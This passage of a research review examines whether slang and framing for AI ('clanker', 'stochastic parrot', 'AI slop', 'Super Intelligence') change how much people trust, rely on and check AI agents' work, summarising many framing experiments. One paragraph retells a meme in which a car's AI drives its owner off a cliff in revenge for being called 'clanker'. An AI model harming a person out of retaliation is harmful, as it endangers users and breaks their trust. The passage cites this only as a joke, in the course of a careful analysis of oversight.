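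The defence that the word comes from *Star Wars* works for "clanker" but not for "wireback". It also doesn't address the complaint about how people use the word, since a sketch can borrow its plot from segregation wherever its vocabulary comes from. But some critics overreach too. One Reddit user claimed that people now use "clanker" for Black people more often than for robots, which nothing in Mütt's collection could establish. Mütt considers it equally dishonest to deny the racist uses and to reduce the whole discussion to them.

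Some users would leave the decision to Black communities, because they think either that the jokes harm Black people most or that Black people know best how slurs work. This puts those communities in a difficult position, because other users criticise members of minority groups who stay neutral or approve of the word. Mütt found that journalists, by contrast, seldom included the views of people from the affected communities, and that the charge of racism usually reached readers through experts on social media.

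The racism debate complicates research on oversight. A person may refuse to say "clanker" because of their views on race, so researchers can infer little from the refusal about that person's opinion of the software.

### Insulting a thing as if it were someone

Five of the articles in Mütt's collection mention Adam Aleksic's point that the insult "clanker" raises a machine to the level of a person. In *Prospect*, Ogilvie says that programmers are celebrating the insult because it shows that people now think of their creations as human enough to be hurt, but Ogilvie names no such programmers. The column also describes a meme in which a car drives off a cliff in 2035 because its AI has caught the owner saying "clanker". The joke only works if the AI is clever enough to listen, remember and take revenge.

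Mütt allows for the opposite reading, in which someone tired of hearing AI described as a mind says "clanker" to make it seem mechanical and ridiculous again. Armin Ronacher defends the word on similar grounds. People also swear at printers without thinking that printers have minds.

The same derisive word could suit a user who half-seriously treats an agent as an enemy and one who treats it as a heap of metal. The difference matters for supervision because the first user may be quicker to suspect the agent of hiding things. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to ask what they expect the agent to do.

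### "AI slop" and "stochastic parrot"

People who call something "slop" may at least have looked at it. Li and Banks (2026) studied how people understand the word in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*. They collected 516 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, some about AI content and others about platforms such as YouTube and Instagram. Each post or comment contained "AI slop" or a variant spelling and was written between January 2023 and 7 October 2025. Li sorted the material into themes, and Banks reviewed and helped reorganise them. A post could fall under more than one theme.

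| Theme | Count | What people said |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | It looks wrong, makes no sense, is cruel or false, or no human made it |
| Platforms that push it | 110 | It floods the feed and the "not interested" button doesn't work |
| Resistance | 103 | Named people are to blame, it harms society, and users should block or boycott it |
| Entertainment | 80 | It is funny or cute, or makes people miss the old internet |

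Many of the defects are visible. Users complained about fused limbs and a sign that read "expror" instead of "exit". Visual faults had a count of 108, cruel or immoral content 92, and factual falsehood, which matters most to someone relying on an agent's report, only 39.

Another 35 concerned where the content came from. Users responding to an AI-generated image in support of transgender children liked the message but objected to the execution, and one wanted a human artist to redraw it. People who reject work because of its origin don't need to find a fault in it. An overseer who rejected an agent's reports for the same reason would let no errors through, but would also throw away all the good reports.

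Not everyone uses "slop" as a condemnation. Some users said they enjoyed it, and one praised a video of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank as "high-quality AI Slop". Li and Banks therefore include disagreement in their working definition of slop, which is AI-generated content that has built-in defects, that platforms help to spread, and that audiences argue about.

The definition of "slop" covers visual content, and most of the examples are videos that people saw in their feeds without asking for them. A manager who asks an agent for a sales report differs from those viewers because she needs the report and has to deal with its faults. Her case is closer to that of open-source maintainers, who call bad AI-written contributions "slop". Even there, the word may be losing its usefulness. One Reddit user in Mütt's collection complained that "slop" has become less useful because people now say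 it about everything. Somebody who applies it to every document an agent produces doesn't help colleagues decide which ones to check.

Neither Mütt nor Li and Banks looked at "stochastic parrot", so its social meaning is more of a guess. If Kelsey Piper is right that it sounds like technical knowledge, people may say it to be seen as well-informed sceptics, much as others say "clanker" to be seen as opponents of AI. But a listener who doesn't care which side the speaker is on can still accept the phrase's claim about how language models work and act on it.

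### Two official disputes about words in autumn 2026

In October 2026 a company and a president both tried to change how people talk to or about AI. The company, Anthropic, published new rules for using its Claude models on 8 October in the *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). One rule, quoted by Dellinger (2026) in *Anthropic Moves Us One Step Closer to Making ‘Clanker’ a Slur*, forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Anthropic said the rule was for extreme cases in which a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. It doesn't apply to ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in creative work, or testing and research. The rule took effect on 12 November. Claude can enforce it by ending the conversation, and Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users.

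Some of the press mocked the rule, including The A.V. Club, which titled its article *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*. Dellinger asked Anthropic what counts as abuse, and an answer might have settled whether "clanker" does, but the company had not responded by publication. Dellinger also found it interesting that the company seemed to focus on the model rather than the user. The Reddit users who say that contempt makes the speaker a worse person could defend a similar rule without assuming that Claude feels anything.

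The exceptions to Anthropic's rule matter more for oversight than the rule itself. They allow pushing back and testing, so a demanding supervisor can still reject Claude's work twenty times, tell it the last version is rubbish and set a trap to see whether it lies about its sources.

President Trump wanted a more flattering term than "artificial intelligence". According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he signed an executive order on 29 September to replace it with "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order covers federal agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents. In October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Novak (2026), in *You’ll Never Guess Who Trump Is Now Calling ‘THE ENEMY’*, quotes the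 post and Amazon's Jeff Bezos, who approves of the change and thinks "artificial" is unflattering because nobody wants an artificial sweetener.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Giella found that by early December, federal officials had mostly complied with Trump's order. In one lapse, a State Department web page describes a programme as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but then uses "AI" four times.

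Technology companies usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses human abilities. Trump's order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever existing law means by "artificial intelligence", which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards human goals. A simple program that sorts benefit claims therefore now counts as Super Intelligence, though its code hasn't changed. A framing experiment needs a change like this, in which the label is new and the system is the same, but the politics would confound the results. An official may write "SI" out of admiration for the technology or obedience to the order, and may write "AI" out of defiance or forgetfulness.

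### Why the word is a poor guide to the checking

Evidence like Mütt's can explain why people pick up a word, what others conclude about them, and why they drop it. It can't show whether they check an agent's work, because comments about a word don't record how the commenter uses agents. Mütt also doesn't claim to know what speakers privately believe.

People's reasons for adopting or dropping "clanker" can also distort comparisons between people who say it and people who don't. Suppose 100 people in a company use the same agent. Forty think poorly of it and check half of its work, while sixty think well of it and check a tenth. Twenty of the sceptics say "clanker", and so do twenty of the others, who are *Star Wars* fans. The people who say the word then check 30% of the agent's work on average, and everyone else checks about 23%. A researcher might conclude that the word is associated with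 vigilance.

Now suppose that ten of the sceptics read about the racist sketches, worry that the word discredits their case against AI, and stop saying it. The people who still say it check about 23% of the agent's work, and everyone else checks about 27%. The same researcher would conclude that people who say the word are more careless, although nobody has changed how much they check.

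## Experiments that change only how a system is named or described

Researchers can avoid such misleading comparisons by randomly assigning people to hear one word or the other. If half the staff hear an agent called a "clanker" and the other half hear it called "the agent", both groups should contain similar shares of sceptics and *Star Wars* fans, so a large difference in checking would probably come from the word. No known experiment has tested "clanker" or "stochastic parrot" this way. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* that experiments on AI wording of any kind are scarce.

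The word "autocomplete" has come closer to being tested. Scientific American describes an experiment in which 300 people chatted with a program for 10 to 30 minutes and judged it as a mental health companion. Everybody used the same program, but the researchers told one group that it was a run-of-the-mill text completion program with no motives, another that it had learned empathy in training, and the rest that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell them something. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023), on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that expectations strongly shaped people's opinions of the tool. But every group heard some description, so it is unclear whether "text completion program" lowered people's opinions or had no effect. The experiment also reveals little about oversight, because users of a companion chatbot have very little work to check.

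*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) examined the randomness that "stochastic" refers to in "stochastic parrot". The study made this randomness visible by showing people ten of a model's answers at once instead of one. It didn't test the phrase itself, because it changed how the answers were displayed rather than how the model was described.

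Other experiments have used milder words. Most found that wording alone had little effect on people's stated opinions. The largest exception came from a study of job titles for machines.

### Ten names for the same system

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) gave each of 397 people, most of them in Britain, one of ten names for a system and told them nothing else about it. The names included "algorithm", "computer", "robot", "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model". People rated whatever the name brought to mind on five-point scales. "Artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 for competence and "sophisticated statistical model" scored 3.44. Differences between the ten names accounted for 18% of the variation in these ratings. People also thought of "artificial intelligence" as more human-like and harder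 to control than a "computer".

Calling AI a statistical model may therefore make it sound less impressive, but the name made no significant difference when the same people judged how well the system would do 13 jobs, such as reading X-rays, compared with a human. "Sophisticated statistical model" was rated less than a hundredth of a point below "artificial intelligence". Apparently, a name can lower people's general impression of a machine without lowering their expectations of it on a given job, and those expectations should decide how much they check. Langer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the comparison with humans led people to group all ten names together as "not a human".

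In a second experiment, 622 people read a story about a worker called Chris. In one version, the system listens to his customer service calls and evaluates his performance. In the other, he works in a factory and the system assigns him a machine part to check. People rated how much they trusted the system to do this well, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The average ratings were as follows.

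| Who or what decides | Evaluating Chris | Assigning his work |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| A human manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |

The system's task affected trust more than its name did. People trusted "artificial intelligence" almost 2.5 points more to assign maintenance work than to evaluate a person. For evaluating a person, they trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.2 points more than "artificial intelligence" and thought it fairer. That difference in trust is about one standard deviation, which is large for a change of label. For assigning maintenance work, "sophisticated statistical model" had the lowest average trust of all the names, but the difference from "artificial intelligence"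 was small enough to be chance.

This conflicts with the assumption that mechanical words lower trust. People may dislike an AI judging a man's tone of voice and find a statistical model less sinister. If so, a colleague who says that a hiring tool is "just statistics" could make others more willing to accept its verdicts. The word "sophisticated" complicates this, because it is a compliment and people who say "glorified autocomplete" don't intend one.

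"Robot" is the closest of these names to "clanker", since both suggest a metal machine, but it isn't contemptuous. In both stories, people trusted a "robot" at least as much as "artificial intelligence". But each average in the table comes from only 40 to 48 people, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

The choice of name can also change a study's conclusion about trust in machines. In the factory story, people trusted the human manager significantly more than an "algorithm" or an "artificial intelligence", but not significantly more than a "computer program" or a "robot". A team that had used only "robot" could have reported that people trust machines with this job about as much as they trust managers.

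### Human-like words against mechanical ones

Critics of AI hype often argue that verbs such as "thinks" and "decides" make people trust machines too much. If so, replacing those verbs with mechanical ones should reduce trust. Inie, Druga and colleagues tested this on 954 people in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). The team included Emily Bender, who helped coin "stochastic parrot", and they prefer to call AI "probabilistic automation".

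The study used eight pairs of invented products, such as two personal assistants and two drones, and each product had a human-like pitch and a mechanical one. For example, an assistant called Cameron was "powered by artificial intelligence" in the human-like pitch and "powered by automatic pattern matching" in the mechanical one. For each pair, every participant read a human-like pitch for one product and a mechanical pitch for the other, and had to choose between the two products.

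When asked which product they would trust more for their own use, people chose the one described in human-like terms 2,544 times (51%) and the one described in mechanical terms 2,441 times (49%). If the wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in seven (p = .14). The split was also 51% to 49% when people were asked which product would give its users better output. With almost 5,000 choices on each question, a strong overall preference would very likely have shown up.

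People did have a preference for some products. They chose the human-like pitch about 56% of the time for the two personal assistants and for a pair of recommendation systems (p = .004 in each case). Both results remain significant after the usual correction for testing eight pairs. For the drones, 57% preferred the mechanical pitch in the first round of the study, but this preference disappeared in the second round, which used a different kind of human-like language.

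A few people misunderstood the mechanical pitches. One would trust Cameron with data "more than any AI", not realising that automatic pattern matching was AI. Another expected a legal tool to be more accurate because they thought it didn't use neural networks, but the researchers had only renamed them "weighted networks". The plainer description made the product more attractive to these readers by hiding what it was. "Stochastic parrot" is unlikely to have this effect, since people who hear the phrase usually know that it refers to AI, but a bland phrase such as "a text prediction tool" on an office software menu might.

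Participants had to choose one of the two products, and many wrote that they distrusted both and chose the one that seemed less bad. A forced choice can show which description people prefer, but not whether a description would put them off using either product. This limitation is important because refusing to delegate is one of the likelier effects of contempt.

Hou and colleagues used much longer texts. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans with no background in computing and analyzed data from 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and purchases. The pages came from published articles, which the researchers edited into a human-like version and a mechanical one. In the human-like version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions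 they do", while in the mechanical version nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions about AI, such as whether it is good for society and whether humans might lose control of it.

Hou's team analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 5 for no effect means that the data are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it makes some. The team treated anything below 3 as inconclusive. When they combined the data for the two technologies, they found evidence of no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, with Bayes factors from 3.82 to 9.17. The result for the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The two packets about language models shifted readers' views of AI's effect on society by the same amount, 0.13 of a point on a five-point scale.

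To test whether reading could change people's minds about AI in one sitting, the researchers gave 97 of the 815 people a packet about the dangers of AI, including an article in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, warns about it. These readers' rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 of a point (Bayes factor for a change: 147,324) and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 (Bayes factor: 36.87), while the average on both questions rose slightly in each of the other groups. The null result for wording is therefore informative, at least on these two questions, because the packet changed people's answers to them. The packet produced no clear change on the other 11 measures, so it is less certain that those measures could have detected an effect of wording.

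The result is also weaker for language models alone, where only seven of the 13 measures pointed to no effect. A Bayes factor depends on how big an effect the researchers are looking for, and when Hou's team looked for effects half as large, only two of those seven measures still had a Bayes factor above 3. The experiment therefore can't rule out small effects of human-like language about chatbots.

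It is unclear how far these findings apply to slang. Hou's team deliberately chose neutral articles so that the author's opinion of AI would not interfere with the wording, whereas "clanker" expresses almost nothing but opinion. Deflationary descriptions can also make claims about accuracy, which the edited wording did not. Changing "the model answers" to "the model outputs an answer" adds no information about how often the answer is right, but Bender's later remark that models are correct "just by chance" is a strong claim about exactly that, whether or not it is true. Hou and colleagues suspect that the substance of a text matters more than its style. If so, "stochastic parrot" could change what people expect of AI even though mechanical verbs do not.

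The readers also spent an average of only 38 minutes on the whole task, whereas a programmer whose team says "clanker" may hear it every day for years. Small shifts could add up over that time, as Hou's team acknowledge. The word could just as plausibly stop sounding derisive and become another name for the software.

### Whether mechanical words put the blame back on people

Part of Armin Ronacher's case for "clanker" is that human-sounding language lets people blame the machine for their own failures. Two of the experiments come close to testing this claim.

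Hou and colleagues had people read short cases in which someone uses an AI system and harm results, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible they were. If Ronacher is right, readers of the mechanical packets should have blamed the AI less and the people more. They didn't, and the Bayes factors for no effect were 6.67 for the user, 6.36 for the developer and 7.32 for the AI. For language models alone, however, the results were inconclusive for the user and the AI, the two parties Ronacher is most concerned with.

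Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, compared these two labels. Some philosophers think that a machine can only be reliable, and that trusting one is irrational because trust belongs between people. The researchers gave 478 people an expert definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then had them read three stories about AI that helps a driver plan, park or steer. Each story used the word from the definition that the reader had been given.

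Dorsch and Deroy predicted that people would blame a "trustworthy" AI less and hold it less accountable than a "reliable" one. On five-point scales, blame averaged 3.50 for "trustworthy" and 3.52 for "reliable", and accountability averaged 3.47 and 3.53. Neither difference was significant. The label also had no significant effect on people's confidence in driving with the system.

The label did change two of eight answers on a questionnaire about accepting the technology. People who had read about "trustworthy AI" thought it easier to use and more benevolent, but they did not report more general trust or more faith in its abilities. Testing eight questions makes a chance positive result more likely, and the researchers had predicted the opposite for benevolence, so these two differences need repeating before anyone relies on them. Both labels were also compliments, so the experiment provides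 little evidence about the effects of insulting ones.

Neither experiment measured whether people who accept responsibility then check more carefully. The cases in Hou's experiment were about strangers, and participants lost nothing by holding a stranger responsible. Ronacher's claim is about people who run agents themselves and would have to fix any problems afterwards.

### Stated trust and what people do

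Experiments with longer introductions to AI have similar results when researchers only ask about trust. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) had 280 Italians each read one of three texts before judging imaginary AI systems. The texts were a history of AI, a technical account of what it can do, and a recipe for tiramisu. Neither text about AI produced significantly more trust than the recipe.

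Participants' trust depended much more on the system's job than on how it was described. They trusted AI most for insurance, less for medicine, and least for personal relationships. They also trusted systems that recommend things more than systems that generate them. People who already liked AI gave higher ratings throughout. The technical text might have had more effect if readers had not found it much harder to understand than the recipe. Even so, the experiment suggests that people's existing opinions of AI affect their trust more than a page of description does, so changing the wording in a manual may do little to improve supervision.

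A smaller experiment gives a reason to use other measures besides questionnaires. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, studied 42 students from computer science courses. Each student did a practice job interview by video and later rated some of their own answers from 0 to 100 for conciseness and anxiety. The students then learned that an AI system would rate the answers too. Half read that it was a "basic" model, which a graduate student had built with a simple algorithm and 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that it was an "advanced" model from Meta, with a deep neural network trained on 63 million news articles. Neither model existed, and researchers had scored all the interviews by hand, in the same way for both groups.

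After seeing the system's scores, the students rated their answers again. Those who believed the model was advanced moved their ratings significantly further towards the system's (r = .44, where 0 means no difference between the groups). Their final ratings were also closer to the system's (r = .42), and they said they were more willing to apply its advice in future interviews (r = .31). Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the system (p = .269).

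If Chu's team had used only a trust questionnaire, they would have reported that the description made no difference. The other experiments that found little or no effect mostly relied on similar questions, so they do not rule out that wording changes reliance without changing stated trust. But Chu's team had only 21 people per group and could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. The result for willingness to apply advice (p = .044) would also not remain significant after correction for the six measures the team tested, although the two results about the students' own ratings would.

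The descriptions in this experiment also gave students information about the system beyond its name. A student who reads that a model learned from 150 transcripts has a reason to doubt it, so it is sensible to give its scores less weight. That supports the competence prediction, but "clanker" gives no such reason. The experiment had no group without a description, so it can't show whether "basic" reduced the students' reliance or "advanced" increased it. It also can't show which group judged better, because the researchers did not plant errors for the students to catch. The later experiments on low expectations, which use metaphors and negative descriptions, have some of the same problems.

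A label may change people's behaviour even when they doubt it. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people talked to two chatbots, one of which the researchers introduced as a human called Sam. Most participants suspected that both were chatbots, but they still disclosed more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting. By analogy, a programmer who knows how good an agent is might treat it differently after hearing it called a "clanker". But confiding is a social act and checking code for bugs mostly isn't, so the way a chatbot is introduced may not affect how people check its work.

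## Experiments that lead people to expect little of a system

Calling an agent "glorified autocomplete" tells others to expect little of it. Several research teams have tried to lower people's expectations of a system and then watched them use it. In some experiments people ignored the bad description, and in one it made them like the system more. None of the tasks required supervising an agent, so the results show what people expect and accept, but are only weak evidence of what they would check.

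### A travel agent described as a toddler

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had people plan a trip from Montreal, picking a hotel and two flights with a chatbot's help. The chatbot was secretly run by customer support workers, hired to answer from a database of hotels and flights and to admit when it didn't cover a question.

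Before the chat, participants read that the bot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, while a control group read no metaphor. Other people had rated the toddler and the teenager as low in competence, and the toddler and the professional as high in warmth. The workers didn't know which metaphor a participant had read. The team excluded 13 participants who suspected they were chatting with a human and analysed data from the remaining 140.

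| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Low-competence metaphor | High-competence metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat: how usable the bot will be | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| After the chat: how usable it was | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| After the chat: willingness to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| After the chat: willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

People who had read no metaphor expected a usability of 2.99, almost as high as the figure for people who expected a professional or an executive. The unflattering metaphors therefore lowered expectations, but after a chat of about 15 minutes the ranking had reversed.

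Khadpe's team explain the reversal with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it departs from what they expected. Someone who expects a system to be like a toddler is impressed when it lists Berlin hotels with a spa, while someone who expects a professional takes the list for granted and notices the question the system couldn't answer. The rival assimilation theory holds that people see what they expect to see, so an unflattering description should lead to bad ratings.

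Which theory fits may depend on how good the system is. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Michalco and colleagues in which people saw good, neutral or bad ratings of a game before playing it. Good ratings led players to rate the game higher if it lived up to them, but lower if it was unenjoyable. Khadpe's chatbot was as competent as a trained person, so anyone who expected it to perform like a toddler was bound to be pleasantly surprised, but a user who expects a useless agent and gets one would not be.

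An insult may also have to be extreme to change how people respond to a system. In a second experiment with 120 people, Khadpe's team compared five metaphors that all suggested warmth but differed in how much competence they implied. Average willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student" and 3.35 for the trained professional. Only the toddler metaphor differed significantly from any of the others.

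In a third experiment, low expectations made people less willing to try the bot. The team described it to 80 new people, who never chatted with it, and asked how likely they were to try it. The average rating was 1.50 for the low-competence metaphors and 2.95 for the high-competence ones. The first experiment did not reveal this reluctance because everyone in it had to use the bot. In an office where people can choose, many of those who hear an agent described as a toddler would never use it enough to find out that it is better than they expected.

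People who expected little of a system and were then impressed might stop checking its work. A programmer who was told to expect rubbish and then sees three tidy pieces of code may relax sooner than a colleague who expected tidy code all along. Khadpe's team did not measure checking, and their chat records give little support to the idea that competence metaphors change behaviour, since the kinds of words people used did not differ significantly between the groups. The metaphors changed people's opinions but not their measured behaviour, whereas Chu's team found the reverse when they called a model "basic" or "advanced".

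Warmth did change behaviour. People who had read a warm metaphor wrote 101 words on average, against 82 for a cold one, and stayed about four minutes longer. They also said they were more willing to cooperate (4.23 against 3.85). This matters for "clanker" because it is a cold word, whereas "toddler" calls something incompetent with affection. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, about 400 people played a game in which they decided how much to entrust to a human or an AI agent. Describing the AI agents as cold led people to entrust less to them. Contempt could therefore lower trust without changing how often people think an agent makes mistakes. But deciding how much to entrust to an agent is closer to delegating than to checking its work.

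### Imaginary help and imaginary harm

In medicine, a placebo effect is an improvement that comes from expecting a treatment to work, and a nocebo effect is a harm that comes from expecting it to hurt. Researchers look for similar effects in people's responses to AI by telling them that an AI is helping them when none is. If disparaging words had a nocebo effect, people would work worse with a system just because they had heard it disparaged.

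Kosch's team first tested favorable descriptions of a system that supposedly adjusted the difficulty of word puzzles to suit each person, although everyone got the same puzzles. In this first experiment, with 255 people in the analysis, one group read that the system responded to their errors, and another read that an AI used a webcam to detect their stress. Only the first description significantly raised people's expectations of their own performance, and neither changed how many puzzles they solved.

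In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the imaginary webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with it and 21.1 without. They solved 61.2% of the puzzles with it and 60.8% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Afterwards they still believed they had done better with the AI, perhaps because nobody told them their scores.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, then tried the opposite. Each of 64 participants completed 400 trials. In each trial, a letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second before a scribble covered it, and the participant pressed a key to say which of two similar letters, such as E or F, it had been. For half of the trials, participants read on the screen that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress, which electrodes on their fingers supposedly measured. For the other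 half, they read that the AI was off.

About half of the participants had read that the system was "cutting-edge" and "reliable" and had improved earlier users' performance. The rest had read that it was "unreliable" and "risky" and had worsened earlier users' performance and raised their stress. This negative description was harsher and more specific than "glorified autocomplete".

People expected the AI to help anyway. They put their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI on and 130 with it off, averaged over estimates made before and after the task. Kloft's team calls this optimism an "AI performance bias" and found no clear difference between those who had read praise and those who had read criticism.

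The evidence for "no difference" is weaker than the phrase suggests. When people rated whether they would do better with the AI on a seven-point scale, those who had read criticism of it averaged an estimated half a point lower, or slightly less, than those who had read praise. The plausible range ran from a full point lower to very slightly higher. The criticism may have made people less optimistic, but on the same estimate those who read it still leaned slightly towards expecting the AI to help.

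Participants also performed a little better when they thought the AI was on. They got 90.1% of the letters right instead of 89.4%, and took 604 milliseconds instead of 611. Practice sped them up more, by 23 milliseconds between the first half of the experiment and the second. The gain in accuracy is about as small as the one Kosch's team dismissed as chance, but Kloft's team had many more answers from each person and could detect smaller effects.

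It is unusual for people to become faster and more accurate at once, because they normally trade one for the other. Kloft's team looked for the reason with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a build-up of noisy evidence. The person answers when the evidence for one letter reaches a boundary. The model has three main quantities:

- The drift rate is how fast the evidence builds up. A higher rate makes answers both quicker and more accurate.
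- The boundary separation is how much evidence the person wants before answering. Wider boundaries make answers slower but more accurate.
- The non-decision time is what the person spends on seeing the letter and pressing the key.

With the imaginary AI on, people gathered evidence faster, had a shorter non-decision time and were slightly more cautious, wanting more evidence before deciding. Both groups became more cautious, although Kloft and colleagues had predicted that caution would rise among people who had read the criticism and fall among those who had read the praise. The criticism's only apparent effect was to shorten the non-decision time a little further. They suggest that people may feel more confident when they think they have AI support.

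This is some evidence against the idea that disparaging a system makes its users more careful. But the participants were judging letters, and the AI produced no output for them to check. Also, only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed in the AI, although the effect on speed did not depend on belief.

Kloft's team checked online whether people had skimmed the criticism. In this check, 90 people read only the negative description and said how they expected to perform. One group had to answer questions about the text correctly before going on, and the other could go on regardless.

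| Expectation with the AI, compared with no AI | Could go on regardless | Had to understand the text |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (4 is neutral) | 5.11 | 4.59 |
| Speed (50 is neutral) | 70 | 61 |
| Extra correct answers out of 200 | 20 | 3 |

Making people take in the criticism removed most of the extra correct answers they expected. The remaining three are indistinguishable from none. They still expected to be faster and do better overall. Asked why, many described AI as a helpful assistant or said they trusted it in general. Only 13 of 180 explanations expressed distrust of the AI.

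The paper's conclusion that optimism about AI is "robust" to negative descriptions is therefore half right. The descriptions didn't make people expect harm, but they did lower expectations among people who had to show they understood them. Nobody in either study read a neutral description, so the full size of that drop is unknown. Slang like "clanker" is easier to understand than the experimenters' text and needs no comprehension test, but it doesn't include the information that the system made earlier users worse at their work.

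A newer experiment suggests that expectations can change without affecting performance or later ratings. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. They thought the mouse had no AI in one round, "predictive AI" in another, and AI guided by a sensor on their hand in a third. They expected to do better with either kind of AI, but their speed and accuracy did not differ significantly between rounds, and neither did their ratings of the workload and the mouse afterwards. With 28 people, however, the experiment could reliably detect only medium-sized or larger effects, and would probably have missed one as small as Kloft's.

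Von Felten and colleagues also cite an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller, who called a standard statistical model "AI". The name changed what people thought of the model but not how much they followed its advice.

### One chatbot with three supposed motives

The experiment with the companion chatbot compares good and bad descriptions more directly. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) assigned 310 people to hear that a chatbot was a mere text completion program with no motives, that it cared about them, or that it was manipulative. About half of them talked to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The others talked to ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules.

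People were much more likely to believe a good description of the chatbot than a bad one. According to Zewe, in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those who heard that the chatbot was caring came to believe it, as did 79% of those who heard that it had no motives, but only 44% of those who heard that it was manipulative. Axios puts the last figure at 24%. Neither account explains the difference, but on either figure most people who heard the warning did not believe it.

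Ruby Liu, who led the work with Pat Pataranutaporn, told Zewe that the negative description prompted people to form their own opinion. If Liu is right, the description was useful even when people disbelieved it, because it led them to look for themselves, as a good overseer does. But the researchers inferred this from people's conclusions and did not count how often anyone tested the chatbot's claims.

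The ratings that people gave afterwards, from 1 to 7, show what the bad description changed.

| Rating | Told "no motives" | Told "manipulative" | Told "caring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| GPT-3: gives effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| ELIZA: gives effective mental health advice | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.26 |

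People who heard that GPT-3 was manipulative trusted it less than those who heard that it had no motives, but rated its advice about the same. Calling it caring raised the rating of its advice by almost a point. The charge of bad intent seems to have lowered only trust, and "clanker" might do the same if people hear it as the name of an enemy.

The descriptions made no significant difference to how people rated ELIZA. People found it repetitive and nonsensical whatever the researchers had told them, and their ratings were so near the bottom of the scale that a bad description could hardly have lowered them. A good description could have raised the ratings a lot but didn't, so a single conversation with a bad program was enough to cancel a recommendation.

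Pataranutaporn's team also report a feedback loop. When people concluded that GPT-3 was manipulative, both their messages and its replies grew more negative as the conversation went on. Because a chatbot picks up the user's tone, a hostile user may get a less pleasant chatbot and feel vindicated. However, this analysis grouped people by the motive they perceived, so a bad conversation could have caused the bad opinion. The finding is also about tone, and an agent that answers curtly may still edit files correctly.

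Two members of the team draw different lessons. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, Ed Finn warns that mistrust breeds more mistrust and that suspicious users will end up fighting AI systems instead of learning to work with them. Pattie Maes told Axios that people should err towards describing the systems as not completely accurate, so that users make up their own minds. Both could be right, since Finn is concerned about users' relationship with AI getting worse and Maes about bad advice that nobody questions. Maes's worry seems more pressing for someone reviewing an agent's work, because a reviewer has to check the work but doesn't have to be friendly to the agent.

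No known experiment has repeated this comparison with a 2026 model. If descriptions matter more for better chatbots, as the difference between the GPT-3 and ELIZA results might suggest, their influence should have grown. But few people had talked to a language model when the team ran the experiment. Many users now have years of experience with these models, so a sentence from a researcher may influence them less.

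### Describing the advice as a chance of failure

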